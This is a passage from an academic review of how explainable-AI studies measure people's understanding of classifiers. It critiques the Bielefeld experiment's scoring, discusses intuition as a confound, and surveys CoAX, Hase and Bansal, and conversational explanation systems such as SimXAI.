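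### Why choosing questions may have helped

Mindlin and colleagues suggest that people process explanations more deeply when they have to decide what to ask. This is plausible, but the groups differed in other ways. The static group was given a long report in each of ten rounds, while the question group read short answers in a chat window and could stop whenever they liked. Mindlin and colleagues do not determine which aspect made the difference, but mention freedom to explore and depth of engagement as possibilities.

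Two details that appear only in the preprint suggest that the static group's behaviour explains part of the question group's advantage. Mindlin and colleagues write that people in the static group often did not change their predictions after the learning phase. Initial and final test scores were also correlated in this group (r = 0.43), but not significantly in the question group. Both findings would make sense if many people skimmed the reports and kept relying on what they already believed about incomes. If so, the question group did better partly because the reports were tiring, and a shorter report might have reduced its advantage.

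*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, later compared a conversational interface with a dashboard, which displays the explanations together on one screen. The conversational interface again led to better understanding, and also to more trust, but people in both groups relied on the system too much.

### What the best participants asked

Within the question group, Mindlin and colleagues compared people with high and low scores for model understanding. The high scorers asked more questions overall, especially the *ceteris paribus* question (what happens when one attribute changes), and made somewhat more use of the question about how an attribute's values are distributed. They typically began by asking which attributes mattered most and then examined individual ones. The low scorers more often started with individual attributes and stopped sooner. Yet both groups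 rated the *ceteris paribus* question as the least useful.

The published paper describes the two groups as the top and bottom 15%, but also as 15 people each. Fifteen per cent of the 53 people who chose questions is only eight, while 15 people are 28%. Together, the two groups made up more than half of the 53, so they were less extreme than "15%" suggests. The number may be left over from the preprint, where the groups also have 15 people each but were selected by improvement instead of final score.

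In the question group, people who asked more questions about specific attributes tended to score higher on model understanding (r = 0.51). The number of such questions accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores. If the correlation is based on all 53 people, the 95% confidence interval for r is roughly 0.28 to 0.69. The correlation appears in the published version but not in the preprint, and the researchers had combined the two questions about individual attributes into one category for the published version, so it needs confirmation with new participants.

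Mindlin and colleagues conclude that explanations should move from an overview to details, as other researchers had recommended. Their data fit this advice but can't prove it, because participants chose their own questions. Someone who is curious or wants the bonus will probably ask more questions and also think harder in the final test. Researchers would have to assign the order of explanations to find out whether it matters.

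### Two tests with different right answers

Mindlin and colleagues criticise an earlier study of an interactive interface for leaving out an initial test, without which readers cannot tell whether the explanations led to good predictions. Their own initial test only partly solves this problem, because it scored participants' answers against people's real incomes, whereas Hase and Bansal had participants predict the model's output from the start.

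Suppose the classifier is wrong about two of the ten people. A participant who knows everything about incomes but learns nothing about the classifier will give the same answers twice, scoring ten in the initial test and eight in the final one. A participant who happens to make the same two mistakes as the classifier, and also learns nothing, will score eight and then ten. The first will seem to have lost understanding and the second to have gained it, although neither changed any answers.

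Mindlin and colleagues do not report how many of the ten cases the classifier got wrong. If it got all of them right, the problem disappears, but the final test could not distinguish knowing the classifier from knowing about incomes.

This problem affects the comparison between the two groups less, because both took the same tests under the same rules. The groups scored equally on intuition, so neither knew more about incomes at the start. They would probably also have been equally good at predicting the classifier, and the researchers could check this by re-marking the ten initial answers against the classifier's outputs.

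### Why the difference between two scores is not a gain

Even with the same key, subtracting the initial score from the final one would not show how much a person had learned. The researchers estimated the difficulty of the cases separately for the two tests, and the Rasch model has no natural zero point. In the version that Schulze and colleagues describe, zero is the average ability of the participants. If the explanations improved everyone's ability by the same amount, more people would get each case right, but the average in the second analysis would again be zero. The estimated difficulty of the cases would fall, and every participant's score would stay the same.

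Educational researchers face the same problem when they follow pupils over several years. In *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021) explain that researchers can compare scores from two occasions only if the scores are on a common scale. They usually do this with "anchor items", questions that appear in both tests and keep the same difficulty. The ten cases in the Bielefeld experiment appear in both tests, as anchor items must, but wherever the classifier was wrong, the right answer in the initial test became the wrong one in the final test. Those cases could not serve as anchors unless the researchers first marked both tests with the same key.

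This affects the preprint more than the published paper. In the preprint, high performers were those whose score had improved by at least three, and low performers were those who had not improved at all. If these figures are counts of right answers, they mix two keys, and if they are estimated abilities, they also mix two scales. The published version avoids the problem by selecting people on their final score alone, but its discussion still mentions participants with the highest "understanding gains".

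### How new the final cases were

Mindlin and colleagues connect the final score with deep enabledness. This link is supported by the fact that participants had to take the test without explanations. According to Buschmeier and colleagues, people with deep enabledness do not need outside resources in front of them, because they can reproduce those resources in their minds.

The choice of cases is a reason to doubt that the final test measured deep enabledness, because the four-field model counts only success in new contexts as a sign of it. The researchers had made the teaching cases by altering the ten cases in the final test, so each of the ten differed by only one to three attributes from a case that participants had studied in detail. Participants had also seen all ten in the initial test.

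Fischer and colleagues warn that repeated questions can produce memory effects. Participants could have remembered their own answers from the initial test and repeated them, although they could not have memorised the right answers because they had received no feedback. The final score would then partly measure intuition a second time. The two scores were correlated in the static group, as one would expect if some participants repeated their answers.

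The final test also came only minutes after the last explanation, since most participants finished the whole study in about half an hour. A few simple rules may have been enough for a good score. Someone who remembered that a large investment gain leads to "over $50,000" and otherwise relied on their own sense of who earns well could have predicted many of the ten cases correctly.

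## Intuition: judgement before any knowledge of the model

In the Bielefeld experiment, intuition means what people know about incomes before they learn anything about the classifier. Psychologists also use the word for quick, effortless judgements and for an expert's trained judgement. A participant's first ten predictions may or may not have involved either of these.

### Prior knowledge, fast judgement and expert intuition

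The experiment uses prior knowledge of the task as a baseline, regardless of how participants reached their answers. In this sense, someone who spent two minutes working out what a 45-year-old clerk probably earns showed as much intuition as someone who answered at a glance.

Dual-process theories, by contrast, concern how people reach an answer, and distinguish intuitive from deliberate thinking, often called System 1 and System 2. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing because the older names wrongly suggest that the brain has exactly two systems. Type 1 processes run by themselves and do not need working memory, the limited store for what a person is currently thinking about. Type 2 processes need it and let people reason about hypothetical situations. On this account, Type 1 processing produces a default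 answer, which Type 2 processing may change. Type 1 processing is typically fast, but a fast answer does not prove that someone used it.

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, the psychologist Wim De Neys criticises the common assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce answers that the other cannot. If he is right, nobody can tell from an answer alone which process produced it. Researchers can still use time pressure to study fast judgement. In a commentary responding to De Neys, Dewey describes a method in which people must give a first answer very quickly, which is meant to prevent deliberation, and then have plenty of time to reconsider. Mindlin and colleagues used time only to exclude people who had rushed through the whole study, so their score cannot separate fast judgements from considered ones.

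Expert intuition comes from practice. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopt Herbert Simon's 1992 definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and this information provides the answer. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers went through specific incidents with them and found a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

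Klein had spent much of his career studying such successes and Kahneman much of his studying errors, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Both hold for an experienced fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse. The first fails for a stock trader, because the price of a share already reflects any public information that could predict how it will change.

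People have intuitions even when these conditions are not met. Told that Julie, who is about to graduate, could read fluently at age four, most people guess a grade average as impressive as her early reading, although the two are not closely related. These guesses feel the same as skilled ones. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning it, rather than by their confidence.

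Lay people who judge incomes probably fail the second condition, since they seldom find out what strangers earn. The Bielefeld researchers also did not test participants' expertise in the subject. A person could in principle develop expert intuition about the classifier itself, which always gives the same output for the same record, but this would take long practice with its outputs, which no participant had.

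### Agreeing with a model one has never seen

Prior knowledge of incomes can easily pass for an understanding of the classifier. Suppose that a person judges 70% of cases correctly and that a classifier gets 85% right. With only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the person is no more likely to be wrong where the classifier is wrong than anywhere else, and the cases divide as follows:

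| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 59.5% | 10.5% | 70% |
| Person wrong | 25.5% | 4.5% | 30% |
| Total | 85% | 15% | 100% |

The person and the classifier agree in 64% of cases (0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15). In a forward simulation test, this person would score well above the 50% expected from random guessing, without ever having seen the classifier.

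The exact figure depends on how the errors overlap. Let b be the share of cases that both get wrong. They disagree where only the person is wrong (0.30 − b) and where only the classifier is wrong (0.15 − b), so

agreement = 1 − (0.30 − b) − (0.15 − b) = 0.55 + 2b

If the person and the classifier never make the same mistake, b is 0 and they agree on 55% of cases. If the person is wrong wherever the classifier is, b is 0.15 and they agree on 85%. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 64%. The true figure is probably higher, because unusual cases tend to mislead both. For example, a cleaner who owns a thriving business may look like a low earner both to a stranger and to a classifier trained on typical records.

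Scoring the classifier's correct outputs and its mistakes separately would show that this person does not understand the classifier. If the person's errors are independent of the classifier's, the person matches 70% of its correct outputs but only 30% of its mistakes, since matching a mistake means making the same one. Someone who understood the classifier would do about equally well on both. The overall score hides this difference, especially if the classifier is rarely wrong.

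To reasonably use their best guess about an income as a prediction of the classifier's output, a person needs to know only one thing about the classifier, that it is usually right. This is perhaps the shallowest possible understanding of it. But the differences between the person's predictions come entirely from what they know about incomes, and they would give the same answers if nobody had mentioned a classifier. Intuition, as the 2024 experiment scores it, is therefore an understanding of the task rather than of the model.

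### The true boundary, the model's boundary and the model's errors

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give this difference a formal basis. They distinguish three things that a person can understand:

- The *task decision boundary*, f, assigns each case its true label.
- The *model decision boundary*, g, assigns each case the model's output.
- The *model error*, z, is 1 for cases where f and g differ and 0 for all others.

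A person has their own approximation of each, and researchers can measure the person's understanding by how close that approximation is to the original. The paper reviews 32 studies with human participants and finds that every quantitative measure of understanding in them concerns at least one of the three. In the Bielefeld experiment, the initial test concerned f and the final test concerned g.

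The paper's main argument is that once people have seen a model's output for a case, an explanation derived from the model alone, such as LIME's, cannot bring them closer to the true answer or help them notice the model's errors if they have no intuition about the task. Intuition here means any relevant knowledge or belief, true or false, such as the belief that older people are less likely to reoffend. The explanation only adds information about g, and the paper assumes that the output is already the best guess about the truth that g can provide. If people cannot see the output, that information can help them predict it.

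Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. When an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with the category "sports", and can use this to predict the model's output. But the alien doesn't know what belongs to sports, so it can't tell when the association leads the model to a wrong answer.

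A person needs intuition to achieve better results with a model than the model achieves alone. Intuition can make this possible in two ways. People may recognise that an explanation highlights something irrelevant, or that the model has the direction of an effect wrong. An explanation can also give them a new idea. For example, a model for detecting fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception. This seemingly odd link makes sense because the fake reviews came from paid writers inventing stays at Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the neighbourhood.

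The claim about errors seems too strong. A classifier may assign a probability of 51% to one output and 99% to another, while the user sees only the two labels. An explanation that reveals these probabilities would not change the best guess in either case, but it would show which output is more likely to be wrong. Even the alien could use this information if the probabilities are reasonably accurate. This objection does not affect the claim about predicting the model, which is more important for the Bielefeld experiment. In principle, the alien could get every case in the final test right. Intuition is thus neither the same as understanding the model nor a logical requirement for it, although the argument assumes someone who makes perfect use of all available information.

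Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment that removed most of people's intuition. They asked 242 people to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 from two attributes, with the help of an AI's prediction and an explanation that highlighted one of the attributes. One group saw the attributes labelled "age" and "education", and a second group saw them labelled "feature A" and "feature B". The second group agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the first.

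Much of this gap comes from the study's design. The researchers wrote the AI's predictions themselves, and half of the predictions contradicted the common belief that education raises income and matters more than age. A participant who held this belief and ignored the AI would have agreed with its predictions exactly half the time. The paper describes the higher agreement as "over-reliance", although its theory implies that people without intuition do best to follow the model.

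Another comparison in the experiment is more informative because the AI's predictions were the same and only the highlighted attribute differed. Participants with the expected beliefs agreed with the AI 91% of the time when the explanation fitted those beliefs and 84% of the time when it did not. The explanation made a difference, but most people accepted a prediction they found plausible even when the stated reason was implausible to them.

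### Using intuition against an AI's advice

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, observed how people decide whether to follow an AI. They define intuition as beliefs or rules of thumb that come from knowledge, experience, instinct or pattern recognition, which combines all three senses of the word. Their 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, either judged incomes or guessed people's professions from online biographies. The participants first judged 16 cases alone, and later judged them again with an AI's prediction and an explanation, while thinking aloud. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on six of them, far more often than usual.

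Participants had three main reasons for overriding the AI. Some already had a strong opinion about the answer. One of them, for example, knew that some truck drivers earn good money and ignored the AI's prediction about a truck driver. Others disagreed with how the AI had used an attribute, or saw signs that its prediction was unreliable. People with only a weak opinion tended to check the explanation for faults and follow the AI if they found none. Strong opinions were not always well founded. One participant immediately chose the higher income based only on a 55-hour working week.

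The study compared explanations that listed LIME's feature weights with explanations that showed the two most similar cases from the training data, along with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

| Share of correct decisions | Alone | With feature weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Professions | 60% | 64% | 71% |

Feature weights seem to have weakened people's confidence in their own correct judgements. When participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer 13 of 31 times with feature weights, compared with 24 of 38 times with similar cases. Chen, Liao and colleagues suggest that similar cases let people form their own opinion first, whereas feature weights draw attention to details they would otherwise have ignored.

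The theory of the three boundaries suggests another reason. Feature weights come from the model alone, but the similar cases also included true answers, which gave information about the task, and showed where the AI had been wrong. The true answers cannot explain the whole improvement, because someone who only copied them would have been right on about 63% of incomes and 60% of professions. The study was small, and Chen, Liao and colleagues call the figures exploratory.

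These results concern people's decisions about the world, not their predictions of the model's output, and the same intuition can improve one and worsen the other. If the participant was right about the truck driver, ignoring the AI led to a better decision. In a forward simulation test, the same belief would have led to a wrong answer, because the AI had predicted something else.

### Keeping intuition out of the score

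Researchers who want to measure people's understanding of a model have to keep people's knowledge of the world from counting towards it. Hase and Bansal made an early attempt in 2020 with 32 students. In their forward simulation test, the students first studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs, but without explanations, and predicted the model's outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again.

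Unlike the Bielefeld baseline, the first round of predictions therefore reflects both intuition and whatever the students had learned from the model's outputs. The Bielefeld participants had seen no outputs before their initial test, so any later improvement could come from the outputs as well as the explanations. Hase and Bansal go slightly too far in attributing improvement between their two rounds to the explanations alone, because the students also saw the examples a second time, and no comparison group reread them without explanations.

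A baseline works best together with a balanced choice of cases. Hase and Bansal's income model was right on about 83% of new records, so someone who knew everyone's true income would predict the model's output about 83% of the time on a random selection. On their balanced cases, where the model is right half the time, this person would score 50%. The person from the earlier example, who is right on 70% of cases, would also score 50% (0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50) if their errors are independent of the model's.

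Balancing does not remove the advantage of people who happen to make the same mistakes as the model. This may be one reason the students already predicted about 70% of outputs correctly in the first round of the forward tests. They may also have learned a good deal from the 16 examples.

With these controls in place, most explanations had no clear effect. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on film reviews and on income data. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, and explanations that compared a case with a typical example raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9 to 10 points. None of the other improvements was statistically significant, and a combination of four methods added almost nothing on the income data. The two positive results are uncertain because the study included twenty comparisons, and on average one in twenty will appear significant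 by chance even if no method works. The margins of error were also wide, typically around ten points either way, so the study may have missed real benefits.

Researchers can also choose a task in which intuition is useless. Replacing "education" with "feature B" partly achieves this. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using artificial time series that nobody has prior knowledge of. Success above chance in such a task must come from what people learned during the study. However, the task no longer resembles the situations in which people normally receive explanations, because a loan applicant already knows what income is and a doctor already knows what a headache is.

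### A resource for learning and a confound in the score

Intuition is arguably a resource, because people need it to interpret explanations. Explanations usually name attributes without defining them, and a statement such as "investment outcome is the most important attribute" is of little use to someone who knows nothing about investments. If the argument about the three boundaries is broadly right, people also need intuition to recognise most of a model's errors. A study that removes intuition may therefore underestimate how much explanations help in practice.

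Those who treat intuition as a confound point out that it can make poor explanations look good. Baer and colleagues cite research on image classification in which people often succeeded although the explanations marked the relevant parts of the picture poorly, which suggests that they simply recognised what they saw. The familiar attributes in the Bielefeld experiment made the explanations easier to follow, but also made it easier to do well without them.

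These positions are compatible because they apply to different stages, learning and scoring. Participants can use everything they know about incomes to make sense of an explanation. When researchers score what participants have learned about the model, they can use balanced cases and a baseline like Hase and Bansal's to keep much of that prior knowledge out of the result.

Even this would not entirely remove the influence of intuition. Chen, Feng and colleagues avoid calling it "prior" knowledge because an explanation can bring to mind something a person already knew. Suppose a participant knows that large investment gains are a sign of wealth but overlooks them in the initial test. If an explanation then mentions them and the participant does better in the final test, the improvement looks like new knowledge of the classifier, but the explanation may only have reminded the participant of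 a fact about incomes. Asking people at the start which attributes matter and in which direction, as Chen, Feng and colleagues did, would reveal some of this knowledge. Researchers could also remind a comparison group that investment gains matter for incomes, without telling them anything about the classifier, and measure how much better they then predict its output.

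## Learned understanding: what people pick up from explanations over time

Learned understanding is what people come to know about a model, or become able to do with it, because of explanations. To show it, researchers need an earlier and a later score on the same task, and a comparison group that sees the model's outputs without explanations, because people learn from outputs too. The Bielefeld score for understanding over time has no earlier score or comparison group, so it does not show how much participants had improved.

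A single score can also obscure the difference between reading an explanation, recalling it shortly afterwards and remembering it a week later. Someone learning about the income classifier from feature importance may predict the output correctly just by reading the explanation on screen. A minute after it disappears, they can still draw on what they have just seen, but a week later they have only what has stayed in memory. They could do well on the first two tests and badly on the third. The Bielefeld learning phase tested people just after each explanation. Mindlin and colleagues wanted participants to apply new knowledge immediately, "rather than expecting long-term retention".

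### Performance and learning

Psychologists have long distinguished between performance and learning. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define *performance* as what people can do during practice or immediately afterwards, which may be temporary. They define *learning* as relatively permanent changes that support long-term memory and transfer, the use of knowledge on unfamiliar tasks. A teacher can observe performance directly but has to infer learning from a later test.

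People and animals can learn without showing it in their performance. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that got no food at the end of the maze kept making many errors. When the experimenters began to feed one such group on day 11, its errors fell immediately to about the level of rats that had received food from the start. The rats in this group had evidently been learning the maze before they got any food.

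Equal performance can also hide differences in learning. In a 1981 experiment by Bloom and Shuell, high-school students studied French vocabulary either for 30 minutes on one day or for 10 minutes on each of three days. Both groups did equally well in a test straight afterwards, but a week later those who had spread out their study remembered more. Sometimes the group that does better during practice does worse later. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) had people practise calculating the volumes of four kinds of object. Those who practised one kind at a time solved more problems during practice, but those who practised the four kinds in mixed order did better a week later.

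Researchers who train practical skills use several tests. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles in physiotherapy* distinguishes a test at the end of training from a "retention test", which usually follows a few hours or days later, when temporary effects have worn off. A "transfer test" measures whether learners can adapt the skill to a different situation.

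The distinction may explain why the Bielefeld groups differed only in the final test. During the learning phase, all participants had just seen the classifier's output for a very similar person and could do well by working from that example. In the final test, they had no such example and had to rely on what they remembered from all ten rounds. If people remember more when they have to decide what to ask, the question group's advantage might have appeared only in that test.

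The experiment did not test this idea. The final test came minutes after the last explanation, much sooner than a normal retention test, although a short delay can be enough. In a 1979 study of arm movements that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people who practised three movements in random order were slower during practice than people who practised them one at a time, but they were faster overall ten minutes later and still faster after ten days.

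A more serious problem is that the two Bielefeld tests differed in more than their timing. They used different cases, and only the tests in the learning phase highlighted what had changed since the previous case. Researchers could settle this by giving both groups equally difficult new cases right after the explanations and again a week later. If choosing questions mainly helps people remember, the groups should score about the same at first and differ a week later. If the static group simply skimmed their reports, they should score lower both times.

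### How comprehension and enabledness may raise each other

Buschmeier and colleagues propose that comprehension and enabledness grow by supporting each other, which they call "bootstrapping". The term comes from research on how children acquire language, where progress at one level, such as the sounds of words, helps with others, such as grammar and meaning. Similarly, people who apply their knowledge in a new situation may comprehend it better, which may in turn enable them to do more.

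Novice programmers can start this process by experimenting with code or by reasoning from its syntax. In the group's example of the while-loop, a novice with some experience of code changes the sample program, runs it and works out from the results what the lines mean. Another novice, who knows the syntax but has little practice, works through the loop on paper to reproduce its results. A novice who experiments without knowing what a stopping condition is for may misread the results and form a false theory of how loops work.

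Buschmeier and colleagues expect that comprehension will sometimes fall as enabledness rises, when a skill such as driving becomes automatic with practice. They cite the psychologist John Anderson's 1983 account of *knowledge compilation*, which has two stages. *Composition* combines several steps into one routine, and *proceduralization* turns knowledge that people can state into an automatic skill.

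A person learning to predict the income classifier's output might begin by reciting a rule, such as that a large investment gain leads to "over $50,000". After hundreds of cases, they might recognise the likely output at a glance but struggle to say why. Researchers who then asked for reasons would find less comprehension than at the start, even though the person's predictions had become faster and more accurate.

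In the four-field model, comprehension and enabledness are both shallow in a novice and deep in an expert. Experts also organise their knowledge differently. A 1981 study found that experts grouped physics problems by the principle needed to solve them, while novices grouped them by the objects mentioned in them. With the income classifier, a novice might remember a clerk and a nurse as separate cases, whereas an expert would see that the same attribute decided both.

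Compilation does not fit this picture of the expert well. If practice makes knowledge harder to put into words, long experience alone should produce people like the self-taught programmer, who writes correct loops but cannot justify them. To become experts in the group's sense, people probably also have to keep explaining what they do, as the scholar of English grammar does.

Bootstrapping is still a hypothesis. Buschmeier and colleagues write that it "could explain" how people move between the four fields, but they support it with examples, not measurements. A test would have to measure comprehension and enabledness several times and check whether one tends to rise before the other. It would probably also have to last longer than most XAI experiments. Driving takes years to become automatic, so people who spend half an hour with a classifier are likely to leave with a few rules they can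 state and some cases they remember.

### What people learn from feature attributions

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) examined how people use this kind of knowledge. The researchers first asked 20 university students to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. Each case had five attributes. Some students saw *feature attributions*, bars that show how strongly each attribute pushed the model towards either answer. Others saw *feature importance*, which showed how strongly attributes supported the model's output but not which output that was. In some sessions, students received no explanation. The researchers identified four strategies and later estimated how common each was in a larger group who could see importance explanations.

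| Strategy | What the person does | Share of sessions, by dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution sum | Decides which answer each attribute favours, weighs the attributes by importance and adds them up | 37–39% |
| Salient-features categorization | Recalls cases that were similar on the attributes that matter most in this case | 18–37% |
| Sensitive-features categorization | Recalls cases that were similar on a few fixed attributes, and ignores the explanation | 22–35% |
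| Importance categorization | Looks for patterns in the importance scores and ignores the attributes' values | 3–7% |

Importance categorization is a misunderstanding of the explanation. One student concluded that a wine belonged to one type whenever "Vinegar Taint" was more important than alcohol, and to the other type otherwise. But an attribute can be important because its value is high or low. In the income example, the investment outcome might be the most important attribute both for someone with a large gain and for someone with none, even though the classifier puts them in different brackets.

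The larger experiment had 335 online participants, each of whom received attributions, importance explanations or no explanations. In each of two rounds, they trained on 10 cases with feedback and then predicted the model's output for 18 cases with explanations and 18 without. The no-explanation group had none in either test. The design therefore separates how well people predict with an explanation in view from how well they predict shortly after losing it.

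People who had trained with explanations generally predicted the model's behavior better than people who had never seen any, even when tested without explanations, although the pattern varied between datasets. This is good evidence that people learn something from explanations that they don't learn from outputs alone. The size of the benefit from training is less certain, because some participants took the test with explanations first and so had seen more of them before the test without them.

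However, many people dropped their strategy of adding up the attribution bars once the bars were gone. Only 32–65% of sessions, depending on the dataset, were still consistent with summing attributions. In the rest, people compared a few fixed attributes, as the group without explanations did, and performed worse than those who kept adding.

Comparing fixed attributes was also the least successful strategy when people could see importance explanations, while using the attribution sum was the most successful. On the income data, these were the only two strategies whose success rates clearly differed. So few people used importance categorization that its low success rate is hard to assess.

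### Inferring a strategy from answers

The online participants did not report their strategies. Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred them with CoAX, a computer model that simulates each strategy and checks which simulation best matches a person's answers. For strategies based on remembered cases, the weight of an old case x′ in judging a new case x is

S(x, x′) = exp(−α · d(x, x′) + A), where A = −0.5 · ln(Δt)

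Here d is the distance between the two cases on the attributes the person attends to, α is the person's sensitivity to that distance, and Δt is the time since they saw the old case. Since exp(−0.5 · ln(Δt)) equals 1/√Δt, a case seen four times as long ago has half the weight. The simulated person forgets a case completely when A falls below a threshold. The probability of each answer is its share of the total weight. For the attribution sum, CoAX instead adds the attributes' scores, counting scores for one answer as positive and scores for the other as negative, and converts the total into a probability.

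CoAX matched people's answers better than three standard machine-learning models did. Based on the error scores, it typically gave the actual answers of participants with importance explanations a probability of about 68%, compared with 55% for the best alternative. For participants with attributions, the figures were about 73% and 65%.

A model with more settings to adjust can achieve a closer match for that reason alone. The researchers therefore also calculated the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra settings and is lower for better models. CoAX still scored slightly better for importance explanations (25.8 against 27.0) and for no explanations (26.0 against 26.7). For attributions it scored clearly worse than a small neural network (25.7 against 21.3), although the paper's table marks CoAX as the best fit there too.

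Besides this comparison, the conclusion that people add up attributions is also supported by what students said while thinking aloud. All those who saw attributions described adding them up. A neural network that predicts people's answers does not show how they reached them. But the estimates of how many people used each strategy do depend on CoAX, and random guessing was the best fit for about 14% of participants.

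Bin Rawshan and colleagues then used CoAX to simulate participants who had trained on between 1 and 13 cases. When the test included no explanations, the simulated participants improved with training and then levelled off. When it included attributions, they did about equally well however few cases they had trained on, since adding up the bars requires no memory of earlier cases. These results are hypotheses about people, but they illustrate how someone can get a high score with an explanation in view after learning almost nothing about the model.

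The large experiment scored only predictions, so it measured "knowing how". The students' comments contain evidence of "knowing that", such as statements about which attributes they thought mattered, but the researchers used the comments to identify strategies and did not score whether they were correct.

### Before and after a conversation

In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) measured online participants' understanding of a subject before and after they discussed it for up to 15 minutes with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024. The subjects were the board game Quarto, the human sleep cycle and the formation of black holes, so the study concerns what people learn from an AI system's explanations rather than what they learn about the system. In one condition, the researchers instructed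 the model only to explain the subject. In the other, they also instructed it to find out what the participant did not understand and adapt its explanations.

The study distinguishes "knowing that" from "knowing how", using the terms of the four-field model. Before the conversation, participants only rated their own comprehension and motivation. Afterward, they answered 14 questions on comprehension and 5 on enabledness.

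| Average over all subjects | Simple instructions | Instructions to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated comprehension before (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Self-rated comprehension after (1–5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Comprehension questions correct, after only | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Enabledness questions correct, after only | 67.0% | 69.5% |

The 277 participants whose data Fichtel and colleagues analysed felt that they understood much more after the conversation. How much they actually learned is unknown, because some may already have known a good deal about sleep, for example. The researchers left out an objective test at the start so that participants could not learn from its questions. They could have avoided this problem by giving the test to a separate group that received no explanation.

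The instructions to adapt made no significant difference to either kind of objective understanding. Fichtel and colleagues still see signs of a benefit, because more people in that condition had very high comprehension scores. But more people also had very low scores, so the adaptive style could have helped some participants and confused others. Participants who offered more explanations of their own tended to score higher on comprehension, but the correlation was weak (Kendall's τ = 0.16), and people who already understand a subject may find it easier to explain.

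Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, did measure objective understanding before and after. Their 60 participants, who were not AI experts, saw explanations of image classifiers from methods such as LIME. One group of 20 then discussed the explanations with EMCEE, a chatbot trained for the purpose. Another group used the general-purpose model that EMCEE is based on, and a control group read about the explanations on its own. EMCEE's users improved more than both other groups in comprehension and in choosing the best of several classifiers using only the explanations.

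These two measures correspond roughly to knowing that and knowing how, since choosing a classifier requires a person to use the explanations. The control group makes it less likely that people improved only because they spent more time on the material. But these participants mainly learned how to read an explanation. The client in the four-field model's loan example can do this from the start and still has to learn how the bank's system decides. Similarly, someone who can interpret LIME's output correctly may know very little about the classifier it describes.

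### Answering with the system in hand

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, report a much larger difference, but on a different kind of test. They modified TalkToModel, an existing system that answers questions about a classifier, by using a language model to conduct the conversation. The new version, SimXAI, used the same classifier and explanation methods. Thirty lay participants used both versions to answer questions about a model that predicts diabetes. They answered 92.1% correctly with SimXAI and 59.0% with the original, excluding questions they marked as unanswerable.

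Participants answered the questions while using the system, and the researchers had designed the questions so that the system's replies contained the answers. Some questions asked for the highest value of an attribute in the data, and others for the most important attribute in a prediction. There were also counterfactual questions, such as what the model would predict if a patient's glucose level rose to a certain value, but participants could ask the system instead of predicting the answer themselves. The test therefore shows only that SimXAI helps users look things up, although Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it improves users' understanding of the model.

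Participants probably got some answers wrong with TalkToModel because the system made errors. In an example from the paper, a user asks what the model would predict at a glucose level of 50, then asks about 105 without repeating the word "glucose". TalkToModel changes the patient's body mass index to 105 instead of the glucose level. A participant who copied the resulting prediction would lose a point despite asking a sensible question.

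SimXAI's result still matters for people who will always have such a system available. In the four-field model, using a resource successfully under familiar conditions counts as shallow enabledness, and a doctor who can get a correct answer in one or two questions may not need to remember it. The test did not separate shallow enabledness from "knowing that", because participants could consult the system to answer both factual and counterfactual questions. Measuring learned understanding would require asking participants about patients they had not discussed, with the chat window closed.

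### The missing delayed test

None of these studies, from the Bielefeld experiment to SimXAI, reports testing people again on a later day. CoAX comes closest to a retention test, but its participants finished in about 35 minutes on average. The experiments therefore show what people can do during a session or soon after it, but not how much they would still know a week later.

A delayed test would help show which kinds of knowledge last. A participant might forget every case but remember that large investment gains lead to "over $50,000", and so predict the classifier's output almost as well as before. Someone who had relied on comparing cases might lose nearly all of that ability. CoAX cannot predict which of them would do better, because it represents all of a person's lasting knowledge as remembered cases and cannot store a general rule.

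## Deep enabledness: applying knowledge of the model in new situations

Someone may remember for months that large investment gains lead to "over $50,000" and still be unable to say what would change the output for a person with an unusual job and no investments. Buschmeier and colleagues use the word "deep" only for people who can handle such cases, and argue that these people must also comprehend what they are doing.

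### What sets deep enabledness apart

Buschmeier et al. describe enabledness largely by how people use resources such as web searches, chatbots and colleagues. Deeply enabled people are *flexible*, meaning they know several resources and choose between them to suit circumstances such as how much time they have. They are also *adaptive*, meaning they still choose well in unfamiliar contexts. They can manage without the resources when necessary. Shallowly enabled people know few resources and use them in one fixed way, for example by typing the same search query every time.

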